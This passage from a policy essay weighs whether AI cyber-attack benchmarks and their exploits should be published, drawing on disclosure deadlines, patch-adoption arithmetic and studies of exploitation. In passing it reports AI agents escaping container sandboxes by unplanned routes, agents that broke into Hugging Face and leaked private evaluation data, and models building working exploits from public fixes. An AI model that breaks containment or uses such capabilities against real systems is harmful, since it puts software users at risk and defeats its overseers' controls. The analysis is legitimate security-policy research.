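The same decision would be harder today. Rohlf, writing about the models of 2024, was confident that releasing the material would put nobody at risk. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security fixes for Firefox, and the model used them to build eight working exploits by itself. Logs of such runs contain attacks that few people could have written.

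Fang and two of his co-authors later worked on *CVE-Bench*, which did release its data and code. Rohlf opposes secrecy but agrees with them that rebuilding old vulnerable software is hard work, which a packaged test saves.

### A test that stayed private

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) withholds far more than Fang and colleagues did, and gives better reasons. It tests whether AI systems are better at exploiting flaws or at repairing them. A test made of public flaws can't fully answer this, because a model may have seen the exploit or the fix before, so the team built five private environments. Four contain flaws that the team had investigated, including some that it had reported to the maintainers but that had no fix yet. The fifth is a modified protocol of the team's own.

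Seven AI systems tried both to attack and to repair the software, and ordinary programs graded them from 0 to 1. Repair scored higher in two environments, averaging 0.50 against 0.33 and 0.38 against 0.32. Attack scored higher in the other three, averaging 0.19, 0.33 and 0.60 against 0, 0 and 0.08 for repair. Open-weight models scored nearly as high as the closed ones. GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 for attack, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60. If that holds more widely, company safeguards can't be relied on to stop people from attacking unfixed flaws, which is a strong reason to keep the details of those flaws private.

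Many repairs also failed later. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 points during the defenders' work at which the original exploit had stopped working, and at 92 of them another exploit still succeeded. In a separate experiment, attackers who could read each repair and respond to it won 115 of 117 rounds, although they also won a round if the repair broke the program.

The team separately tested three AI systems on 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them and repaired 178. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167 and repaired 120. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it attacked, 175 to 161, but that difference could be chance.

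Heldt and colleagues warn that the effect of disclosure can't be separated from other differences between the public and private collections. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96% of its attacks on public flaws, while the best attack score in the private environments was 0.60, but this gap doesn't show that models do well on public flaws because they have seen the answers. The models were different, the private tasks gave partial credit while the public ones were pass or fail, and the agents working on public flaws received reports of the crashes. The researchers also chose the private software because they knew it well, and it may be harder to attack.

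The researchers released anonymised results and the analysis scripts, so readers can recompute the tables. They withheld the programs, exploit instructions, repairs, run logs, private test inputs and detailed scoring rules. They also replaced the names of flaw types with labels such as "Group 1", since a name might help someone find an unfixed flaw.

Readers can therefore check the arithmetic but not the test itself. In two of the private environments, no system in the comparison earned any credit for a repair. Those flaws may be very hard to fix, or the graders may have been too strict, and the published scores would be the same in either case. Heldt and colleagues examined 41 of the checks that grade one task. Seven of these passed a version of the program that didn't work at all, although a separate check caught it. The team didn't manage to replay the complete set of checks. They invite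 other researchers to apply for controlled access and promise to help them reproduce the whole study, which is much better than offering only a score.

Their two reasons for secrecy would apply for different lengths of time. The danger to users mostly ends once the maintainers have fixed the flaws and people have installed the fixes. But Heldt and colleagues also describe a "reproducibility dilemma," in which others can't repeat a study without its tasks but publishing the tasks risks contamination. That reason alone would justify keeping a test private for as long as anyone uses it. Supporters of publication can answer that this protects the test, not the public, and that researchers can build new tests. Keeping a test private doesn't fully protect it either, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

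### What a score says about risk

Another argument for withholding is that the public gains less from these tests than their publishers suppose. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk depends on how often criminals would use an ability and how much damage they would do with it. A test measures only whether the model has the ability. Criminals may ignore an ability that saves them little money, doesn't let them reach more victims or is hard to use.

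Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write such messages well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The difficulty of writing the messages may never have been what limited phishing.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. The three models they tested agreed to help with at least 90% of them and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate. The answers helped people use known techniques somewhat faster, but a complete beginner couldn't have carried out an attack with them.

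If governments can't judge risk from a test score, it matters less whether outsiders can reproduce the score exactly, which weakens the case for publishing the tests. It also weakens the case for withholding them, because if success on test tasks leads to few real attacks, publishing the tasks may also lead to few. Lukošiūtė and Swanda published their questions partly so that others could reproduce the results and partly because AI companies had already documented similar misuse.

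Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that broad testing gives early warning of abilities that criminals don't use yet. That objection looks stronger now than it did in January 2025. They themselves wrote that AI might soon automate the later steps of a ransomware attack, and the JadePuffer case came 18 months later.

One recommendation is to use tests that copy what real attackers do, compare AI with the tools attackers already have, and count the costs. A government would learn much more about risk from a realistic test of ransomware on a company network than from a set of puzzles. The realistic test would also be far more useful to a criminal, so there will be more reason to keep parts of these tests private as they get better at measuring risk.

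## The case for releasing in part, after fixes

Supporters of partial release would publish what others need to run a hacking test, hold back the working attacks, and release more as the flaws are fixed. They borrow this approach from coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a vulnerability privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. It works well for a flaw that one company can fix for all its users, but less well for much of what an AI hacking test contains. Even a fixed flaw can stay dangerous for months because people are slow to install updates.

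### How coordinated disclosure works

The finder of a software flaw first reports it privately to the maintainer, with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer checks the report, writes a fix and releases it. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out, or at a deadline if no fix has appeared. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds a last phase, getting people to install the fix.

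CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps when a finder can't reach a maintainer or when a flaw affects many products. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software). It also starts planning to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact.

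In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a 45-day disclosure deadline that applies whether or not a fix exists (CERT/CC, 2000). The deadline is meant to stop vendors from ignoring a report forever. Some people complained that 45 days was too long, and others that it was too short. GovTech quoted the security expert Paller, who said that "the bad guys don't need 45 days" but also thought that CERT/CC would be criticized whatever it did.

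CERT/CC argues in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that its 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter one wouldn't help. It also argues that if no responsible body published flaws, the people who found them would feel forced to do so themselves to pressure vendors. The centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

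The best-known deadline is 90 days, made popular by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to ship a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to update. A fix on day 47 therefore leads to publication on day 77. If day 90 comes without a fix, the team publishes anyway, though it may grant a vendor that is nearly finished another 14 days. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

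Vendors also have an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO (2018) reviewed in 2024 and left unchanged. A companion standard on handling reports is under revision, and a round of comments on the draft closed in February 2026. Both standards concern vulnerabilities in a product or service, and neither's stated scope covers collections of runnable attacks.

### How AI is changing the deadlines

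A long deadline makes sense only if other people are unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the security researcher Himanshu Anand thinks this is no longer true. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned, according to Resilient Cyber's summary, that the time between when a flaw is discovered and when attackers use it is shrinking from weeks to days or hours.

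Secrecy about a software flaw can fail quickly, as it did with a serious flaw in the Linux kernel. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk (2026) recounts that the first researcher to report it followed the usual Linux practice of publishing the fix but telling only a closed group of engineers why it mattered. A second researcher independently reported the flaw just nine hours after the first. In *The vulnerability bottleneck has moved*, evahill1 adds that Linux distributors agreed on 7 May to keep the matter quiet for five days, but an outsider published a detailed attack within hours. According to jefftk, somebody had noticed the fix and worked out what it was for.

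AI makes it easy to recognise which published code changes are security fixes. When jefftk showed three chatbots a published fix, all of them identified it as a security fix. Given only the changed lines of code, one rated this certain, one likely and one unlikely. Each chatbot had a single try, with no ordinary changes for comparison, so the test shows only that the method can work.

Some maintainers have responded by giving up on secrecy. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a maintainer who was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model is "trivially discoverable by others", and lists other projects that seem to agree. The Linux kernel team never allowed much delay. It will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*). In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux,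 proposed treating any security bug found by AI as public (quoted in Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). The kernel project then adopted a version of this. Its new guidance treats AI-assisted findings as public because several researchers tend to make them at the same time (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*).

AI companies and security firms disagree about how long vendors should have to fix a flaw before it is made public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Google Project Zero hasn't made the same change, and its *Reporting Transparency* still lists 90-day deadlines for flaws it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026. VulnCheck, which sells information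 about vulnerabilities, allows 120 days in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* but treats any published fix as public disclosure.

People who want shorter deadlines mostly want defenders to hear about flaws sooner. This is a weak argument for publishing test tasks sooner, because nobody needs a runnable attack task to install an update. A test builder can hold the task back for a few months after the vendor announces the flaw.

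### What happens after the fix

Suppose that a vendor ships a fix 60 days after the report, and that half of the remaining unfixed installations update every 30 days. The numbers are only an illustration. On day *t*, counting from the report, the share still exposed is

0.5^((*t* − 60)/30), for *t* ≥ 60.

A vendor could call a flaw "patched" on day 60, day 90 and day 150, but a working attack published on the later dates would affect far fewer machines. If the program has eight million installations and a test builder publishes the attack on day 60, it works against all of them. On day 90 it works against four million (50%), and on day 150 against one million (12.5%).

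The table shows how the current policies apply to the same fix. The dates are for the first public details, which may include much less than a working attack.

| Policy | First public details | Installations without the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Day 45 | 100%, as there is no fix yet |
| Google Project Zero | Day 90 | 50% |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Day 30 or 45 | 100%, as there is no fix yet |
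| VulnCheck | Day 60 | 100% |

Anthropic can extend its deadline by 14 days for a vendor that is making progress, but even then the details of a less serious flaw would come out on day 59. Anthropic generally plans to wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes the full technical details, so in this example it would publish them on day 90. It may wait longer if the fix is hard to install or the flaw affects unusually many users.

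The example also assumes users can get the fix on the day the vendor ships it. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, points out that they often can't. When a chip maker fixes its software, phone makers still have to build the fix into their own updates, a delay Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". If it lasted 60 days in the example, nobody could update before day 120, and half the phones would still be exposed on day 150. Since July 2025 Project Zero has tried to shorten the gap by announcing, about a week after each report, which product has a flaw, without yet giving technical details.

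Some exposed machines would be in danger even without the publication, because a skilled attacker could have worked out the flaw from the fix on day 60, as GLM 5.3 did with the Firefox fixes. Waiting protects people from attackers who would use a ready-made task but wouldn't study the fix themselves. There will be fewer such attackers as AI gets better at working out flaws from fixes.

### MobileCybench

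The clearest attempt at partial release so far is *MobileCybench*, which researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley presented in September 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find flaws in 13 open-source Android apps, some with over ten million downloads. The team wrote the 495 checks, called probes, with AI help and spent about 30 hours of its own time on each app.

A probe tests whether one of an app's security rules still holds after an attack. For example, one of the apps reports the phone's location to a home-automation system, which can unlock the front door when the owner comes home. No other app should be able to change that location, so a probe compares the recorded location before and after the attack. Many other tests check for one known flaw, so their graders can reveal it. A probe contains only the rule, so the team could publish all 495 probes without describing any unfixed flaw.

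In one setting, the attacker has an app on the victim's phone. In the other, the attacker works remotely, with an ordinary account on the server that the victim's app uses. Five agents made two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt. With only the compiled apps, the best agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, broke a rule in seven of the 13 apps when attacking from the victim's phone. When attacking remotely, each of the five agents broke a rule in two of the 12 apps that have a server. Giving agents the source code raised the success rate across all agents and both settings from 28.8% to 32.8%.

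All of these successes came from probes written for a particular app. The general probes, which look for signs such as crashes, never detected anything, so every agent would have scored zero on a test that relied on them. The scores of the two agents built on Claude are probably too low, because Anthropic's filters interrupted 25% of the runs with Opus 4.8 and 42% of those with Opus 5, although the company had approved the team's account for security work.

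To find out which flaw an agent had used, the team reran the attack on pairs of app versions that were identical except for one flaw. It prepared pairs for 24 flaws, 19 of which the agents had found. Comparing the two versions in a pair reveals exactly where the flaw is, so these pairs are among the most sensitive parts of the test.

The team told maintainers about 23 previously unreported flaws. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 12 of them, fixing seven and acknowledging the other five. Six of the 23 had public catalogue numbers.

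The team released the software that runs the test, all 13 app environments and all the probes. It also released the pairs of versions for five of its own flaws that were already public. It held back the other pairs, the agents' exploits and the run logs. It promised to add the remaining pairs "as their fixes ship" but gave no date.

That promise has two problems. In the worked example, every installation is still exposed on the day a fix ships, so it would be safer to wait at least another month or two. The promise also sets no deadline for flaws that maintainers never fix. CERT/CC would publish those after 45 days, but the team could end up withholding them forever.

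Holding back the exploits also protects some flaws much better than others. All five agents found the same four flaws, whose details the team was keeping secret. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, found only six flaws, all of them also kept secret. Someone with that model and the public environments could probably find several of them again in a few hours. They could also do this without the test, since the apps are free to download, but the environments come with accounts and sample data already set up, and the probes show when an attack has worked. Secrecy better protects four other withheld flaws, each found by only one of the five agents.

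### SandboxEscapeBench

AISI divided its escape test differently, publishing tasks based on old, well-documented weaknesses and keeping a second set private. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the 18 tasks in the public set, SandboxEscapeBench. In each one, an agent starts inside a container and tries to read a flag stored outside it. The container runs inside a virtual machine with no known weakness, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

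AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites security and the integrity of the evaluation as reasons for limiting the release. Keeping some tasks private keeps dangerous material from attackers and answers from the models that AISI will test later. Marchand and colleagues argue that the public tasks give attackers nothing new, because the tasks use only well-known mistakes or weaknesses that the team added deliberately, and because anyone can already tell a model to escape from a real machine with no protection around it.

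Both arguments are fairly convincing for the tasks as the team designed them, but during development, models found four ways out that the team hadn't planned and had to close. As in ExploitGym, a run log may therefore contain an attack that the designers didn't intend.

In the first experiments, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. No model solved any task in the two hardest of the five difficulty levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the agent broke it. Part of the improvement came from a higher token limit (tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes). The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the earlier ones only 2.5 million.

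The public set can therefore no longer be used to rank the best models by how well they escape, but companies can still use it to compare weaker models or check whether their own containers would hold. Marchand and colleagues advise developers of AI agents not to rely on an ordinary container alone, and cite British government guidance that treats a virtual machine as the minimum. Companies can follow that advice without seeing the private tasks.

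Rapid progress in AI is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for fixes before publishing. The paper appeared in March 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If AISI had held back the 18 tasks for 90 days, they would have come out after the model that made them too easy. AISI had no need to wait because the weaknesses were old, but a test built from recent flaws might be out of date by the time it was safe to publish.

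### Where the comparison with disclosure fails

Coordinated disclosure depends on somebody who can fix the flaw. Often no such person exists for a misconfiguration, an unsafe setting in software that otherwise works as intended. Marchand and colleagues separate these mistakes, which each operator has to correct, from flaws that an update removes. If thousands of companies have made the same mistake, an evaluator can't warn them all in private or wait for an update to fix it.

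Supporters of partial release can reply that tasks exploiting unsafe settings should come out immediately, because operators can't correct a setting they don't know is dangerous, and software manuals already warn about many of the common mistakes. This is a good reply for known mistakes. If an agent discovers an unsafe combination of settings that nobody has described, the evaluator could first ask the software's developers to change the defaults or add a warning, which would at least protect new installations.

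Old devices are a harder problem, because many of them will never get an update. In the worked example, only about 0.02% of installations would still be exposed a year after the fix, which is far too optimistic for most products. If 10% of installations never update and the rest follow the same pattern, 55% are exposed on day 90 and about 21% on day 150. The share never falls below 10%, however long the evaluator waits. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an article abstract that warns of growing risks from unsupported old systems and calls for governments and vendors to coordinate the installation of fixes on a large scale.

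Test builders can reduce the risk to people who haven't installed a fix by choosing their software carefully. Most browsers update themselves, while a home router may run the same flawed program for ten years. A test without routers and similar devices would be safer to publish, but it would measure less of AI's ability to attack some of the easiest targets for criminals. The more common argument for release is that CERT/CC doesn't wait for everyone to install a fix either, and that owners who know about a flaw can disconnect or replace an old device. This argument is weaker because a warning is enough for owners to do that, without anyone publishing a working attack.

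Waiting for fixes is also harder when a test is large. Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws one at a time, and ExploitGym has 898 tasks. If the builders of a large test wait for the slowest maintainer, they may never release it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes will come, but the maintainers are far behind.

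Publishing at the deadline instead could reveal many unfixed flaws at once. In June 2026, VulnCheck counted 168 of Anthropic's findings that would reach the 90-day limit within the next 30 days, and ten that had already passed it but that Anthropic hadn't revealed. Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. That helps the project's maintainers, but it doesn't settle when a test containing all of those flaws should come out.

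*MobileCybench* releases each flaw separately, which works but makes the scores harder to compare. An agent that finds three of the five public flaws has taken a different test from one that finds 14 of 24. Each addition therefore needs a version number, and testers have to rerun old models on the new version. Readers also need some assurance that the tasks added later are the ones behind the original results. For its bug reports, Anthropic already publishes a hash of each finding, which is a short code calculated from the contents, and anyone can later check the full details against it. A test builder could do the same for every task held back.

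An attack may also rely on a general technique that works on many flaws. An agent that finds a reliable way around a browser's defences can use it again on the next flaw, so its run log is still useful to an attacker after everyone has installed the fix for the first. Shevlane and Dafoe's example of master-key locks raises the same difficulty.

Existing policies allow for this to some extent. CERT/CC gives more time when the remedy requires a change to a standard, and when many projects share the same weakness, Anthropic aims to help every affected maintainer before the finding becomes public. But a new defence against a general technique could take years, and perhaps nobody will build one. In the meantime, an evaluator could publish how far each attempt got, as ExploitBench does, and keep the full logs private or share them only with approved researchers. The *MobileCybench* team promises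 to add material as fixes ship, but this seems to cover only the pairs of app versions. The team gives no date or condition for releasing the exploits and run logs, where an attacker would look for a technique to reuse.

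## Whether published exploits help attackers

Published exploits help some attackers, but the research gives only a rough idea of how much. Most studies measure what happens after someone announces a flaw or releases a fix, not after someone publishes a working exploit. Most of the careful studies also predate AI models that can write exploits. A criminal with such a model can now turn a public fix into an exploit for a few thousand dollars, and so has less need for published ones.

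### What publication adds

The dispute is over how many successful attacks would not have happened without publication. Timing matters a great deal, because a criminal who would have written the same exploit three weeks later gains three weeks in which more machines lack the fix. Publication may also prevent some later attacks by prompting people to update sooner. Counting every attack that follows an exploit's release can therefore greatly overstate the effect of publishing it.

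Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, treat the attacker's decision as a matter of profit. An attacker pays a fixed cost, *C*, to write or obtain an exploit, and then a small cost, *c*, for each attempt to use it. Suppose the attacker makes *K* attempts, a share *v* of the targets is vulnerable, and each break-in brings in *b*. In slightly simplified form, the attack pays if

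*C* < *K*(*bv* − *c*).

Publishing an exploit lowers *C*, while installing fixes lowers *v*.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A criminal plans 100,000 attempts at one cent each, one target in a thousand is vulnerable, and each break-in earns $50. The 100 break-ins earn $5,000 and the attempts cost $1,000, so the criminal would make $4,000 before paying for the exploit. If a specialist charges $20,000 for it, the attack would lose money, and publishing a free exploit would cause an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen. If an AI model can write the exploit for $2,000, the attack is profitable anyway, and publication only saves the criminal $2,000.

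Once half of the vulnerable machines have the fix, the attack is worth only $1,500 before subtracting the cost of the exploit. A criminal who doesn't have the exploit won't pay $2,000 for it, but might still use a free one. So even when AI makes exploits cheap, a published one can lead criminals to attack the machines that still lack the fix.

### Attacks after disclosure

Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. The records covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret during part of the study, so the researchers could use them as a comparison group.

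In the paper's simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a fix for a published flaw removed 0.48. But the calculation seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, and the table lists the change as a rise. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publishing to about 0.25, less than the standard error of 0.33 given for the original figure, and nearly eliminates the effect of a fix.

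The paper's regressions don't depend on that table. Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself over time and found that a flaw with a fix attracted 0.17 more attacks a day than a published flaw without one, and 0.28 more than a secret flaw. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no fix, but 16 days after if the fix came out at the same time. They conclude that attackers were learning from the fixes, more than two decades before AI models could help them do so.

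The study also included a variable for whether an exploit, or an explanation of how to write one, was public. This result is the most relevant to AI tests, but it is nearly useless. The estimate was −5.13 attacks a day with a standard error of 9.45, so it is compatible with a large increase or a large decrease. Attackers had tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws, and because of how the researchers set up the regression, the estimate depended on a single flaw.

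The records show that old flaws can stay useful to attackers. In the periods when someone attacked a flaw that had a fix, the fix was on average 771 days old. Automated worms may have made many of those attempts without anyone choosing the target, but a test builder still can't assume that a two-year-old N-day is harmless.

Arora and colleagues also cite earlier research, some of it their own, which found that early disclosure makes vendors release fixes sooner. This finding supports Schneier's point about public pressure.

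A much larger study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once. It found that attacks on fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but that the total number of attacks was about the same. On an LSE blog, Mitra and Ransbotham say they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, and that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. They think the early end shows that full disclosure speeds up defences too, because attackers move on when an attack stops working.

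The same number of attacks would probably do more damage if they came earlier and were spread over more firms. Alerts record attempts, whether or not they succeed, and an attempt is more likely to succeed in the first week, when few machines are protected, than in the tenth.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many other flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. If the same is true of exploits, releasing hundreds at once in a large test would be worse than releasing them gradually. People have reported an exceptionally large number of new flaws in 2026.

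The main weakness is that the people who found each flaw chose how to disclose it. Someone may publish at once because the flaw is easy to exploit or because attackers are already using it, and either would produce earlier attacks. The alerts are also old, dating from 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

### How soon exploits and attacks appear

Most flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, checked 75,807 catalogued flaws against two common collections of exploit code. Only 3,164 had a public exploit at any time in the six years studied, and about 4.1% had one within a year of publication. For those that did, the median delay was two days, though a few very late exploits raised the mean to 91.

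A reference exploit or successful run log published with a test is therefore often the first public attack on that flaw. If a flaw has gone two years without a public exploit, one was unlikely to appear soon anyway. Private exploits may exist, but these collections can't show how many.

The share of flaws with public exploits seems to have grown, although companies count differently. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* puts it at 19% of the 21,667 flaws the company collected in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint tracked only 239 flaws that attackers were actively using in that period. Even if all 239 had public exploits, attackers were using less than 6% of the flaws that did. VulnCheck (2026) likewise reports that public exploit code increased significantly in 2025, while only about 1% of flaws had confirmed attacks.

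Attackers evidently have more exploits than they use, so publishing one more usually makes no difference, but the exceptions could still cause large losses. An exploit for a program that runs on thousands of company networks is worth far more to a criminal than a hundred exploits for programs few people have installed.

The newest figures on speed look contradictory:

| Source | What it reports | Figure |
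|---|---|---|
| Google | Mean time from fix to first attack | 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024, about −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Median time from publication to confirmed exploitation | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Share of exploitation that starts within a week of disclosure | 71% in the third quarter of 2026 |

The Google series comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a fix existed. Publishing a test made of N-days can't have caused those attacks. The average is also of little use for judging N-days, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can outweigh many that they started using after the fix.

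*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck confirmed new exploitation of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. For 23.43% of them, the evidence dated from the day the flaw was published or earlier, down from 28.93% in 2025. The code in VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* counts the days from a flaw's publication to the date the company listed it as exploited, so an attack that nobody noticed for two months is recorded two months late. Part of the drop from 120 days to 80 could come from faster detection.

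The Rapid7 figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) and a median of 80 days must describe different sets of flaws. A company that mostly investigates new, widely attacked flaws will see faster exploitation than one that also records first attacks on old plugins.

Garrity's most informative figure may be the number of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. It was 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and roughly 200 in the first half of 2026, which Garrity describes as steady. In that half-year, the number of published flaws rose 45% from the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%. If attackers were mainly short of flaws to exploit, the number of newly exploited flaws should have risen more. But exploitation often comes to light long after publication, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's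 *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

### Serious flaws attract both

None of these figures shows what would have happened without a public exploit. A flaw that gives full control of a popular program attracts both researchers, who publish exploits for it, and criminals, who attack it. Published exploits and attacks would therefore rise together even if no criminal read the exploits. Attacks can also lead to published exploits, since researchers often reconstruct and publish attacks they have seen in use.

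Householder and colleagues tested some factors that might lead to both public exploits and attacks. A higher severity score raised the chance of a public exploit only slightly, so severity alone probably doesn't explain the connection between the two. The type of flaw mattered much more, and attackers presumably prefer some types too.

The same problem affects stories about individual flaws. For example, Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on a Fortinet security product within six days after exploit code was released. The attackers may well have copied the code, but they may also have started working on the flaw weeks earlier.

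*Responsible Exposure?* (2020), by Kenna Security, a company that helped businesses decide which flaws to fix first, covers 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. It reports that attackers gained an average advantage of 47 days when exploit code came out before the fix. Early exploits did not make companies fix flaws more urgently. Defenders are ahead most of the time if the fix comes first, according to the company's *Prioritization to Prediction*.

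This supports waiting for a fix before publishing, but publication doesn't account for all of the 47 days, because attackers have often already found the flaw when an exploit appears before a fix. Kenna Security also studied only flaws that attackers had exploited, which leaves out every published exploit that attackers ignored.

WannaCry, the worm that shut down hospitals and businesses in 2017, is a clearer case of a published exploit helping attackers. It used an exploit that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had put online about four weeks before the attack. Microsoft had released a fix 59 days before the attack, but many victims still hadn't installed it. Publishing an exploit after the fix can therefore do enormous damage if the exploit is reliable, the software is widely used, and the attack can spread by itself. Few test tasks meet all three conditions, and a test builder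 can leave out those that do.

Researchers could get better evidence from the tests themselves. *CVE-Bench*, for instance, uses 40 flaws chosen from those published in a six-week period. Someone with honeypot records could compare attacks on those 40 before and after the test came out, and do the same for similar flaws from that period that the test omitted. The two groups would differ somewhat, because the team kept only flaws it could reproduce. But the researchers would know exactly when the test became public, and that date was unrelated to attackers' activity.

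### Criminals' use of open AI tools

Criminals use AI hacking tools that were released for legitimate purposes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting break-ins by people using open attack frameworks. Developers had built these frameworks for red teaming, in which specialists attack an organisation at its request to find its weak points.

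Artex is the framework that gets the most attention. It was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five other frameworks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* lists three more open tools that criminals have used in real attacks: PentestGPT, HexStrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI. The maker of HexStrike-AI had withheld parts of it to avoid helping attackers, but criminals still used the parts that were released.

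According to the NCSC, these tools attacked only familiar weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. They worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In terms of the profit calculation, the tools mainly make attacks cheaper.

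The timing doesn't prove that releasing the tools caused the rise. The NCSC blames the combination of open frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to company models. Those models were also improving over the same months. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had released fixes at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Perhaps the frameworks became dangerous only once cheap models were good enough to run them. If so, anyone who released a framework when models were weak could not have judged its effect from attacks in the first few months.

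None of these accounts describes criminals using a published AI hacking test. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a containment failure, not a criminal reusing ExploitGym's tasks. A framework is also more convenient for criminals than a test, because it can attack any target they choose, while a test contains a fixed set of old flaws and a lot of grading software they don't need.

The lack of known cases of attackers using published tests is weak evidence that the tests are harmless, because investigators would have trouble recognising such a case. An exploit copied from a test leaves the same traces on a victim's machine as the same exploit from anywhere else, and a criminal who uses the test only for practice leaves no trace of it there. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding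 that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to the police, and adds that an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with an AI company.

### Exploits built from public fixes

The best evidence on how much attackers need published exploits comes from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (June 2026). It examined how far models could get with only what a vendor makes public when it fixes a flaw.

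The Firefox test used 18 flaws in the browser whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days. Six models received the changed code, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and versions of the program from before and after the fix. They had no internet access, so they could not look up existing exploits. Each model had three attempts to trigger each flaw, then three attempts to turn each success into a working exploit.

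Claude Opus 4.5 triggered two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Claude Mythos Preview 14. The models differed more at the next step, building exploits. Mythos Preview built exploits for eight flaws in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none.

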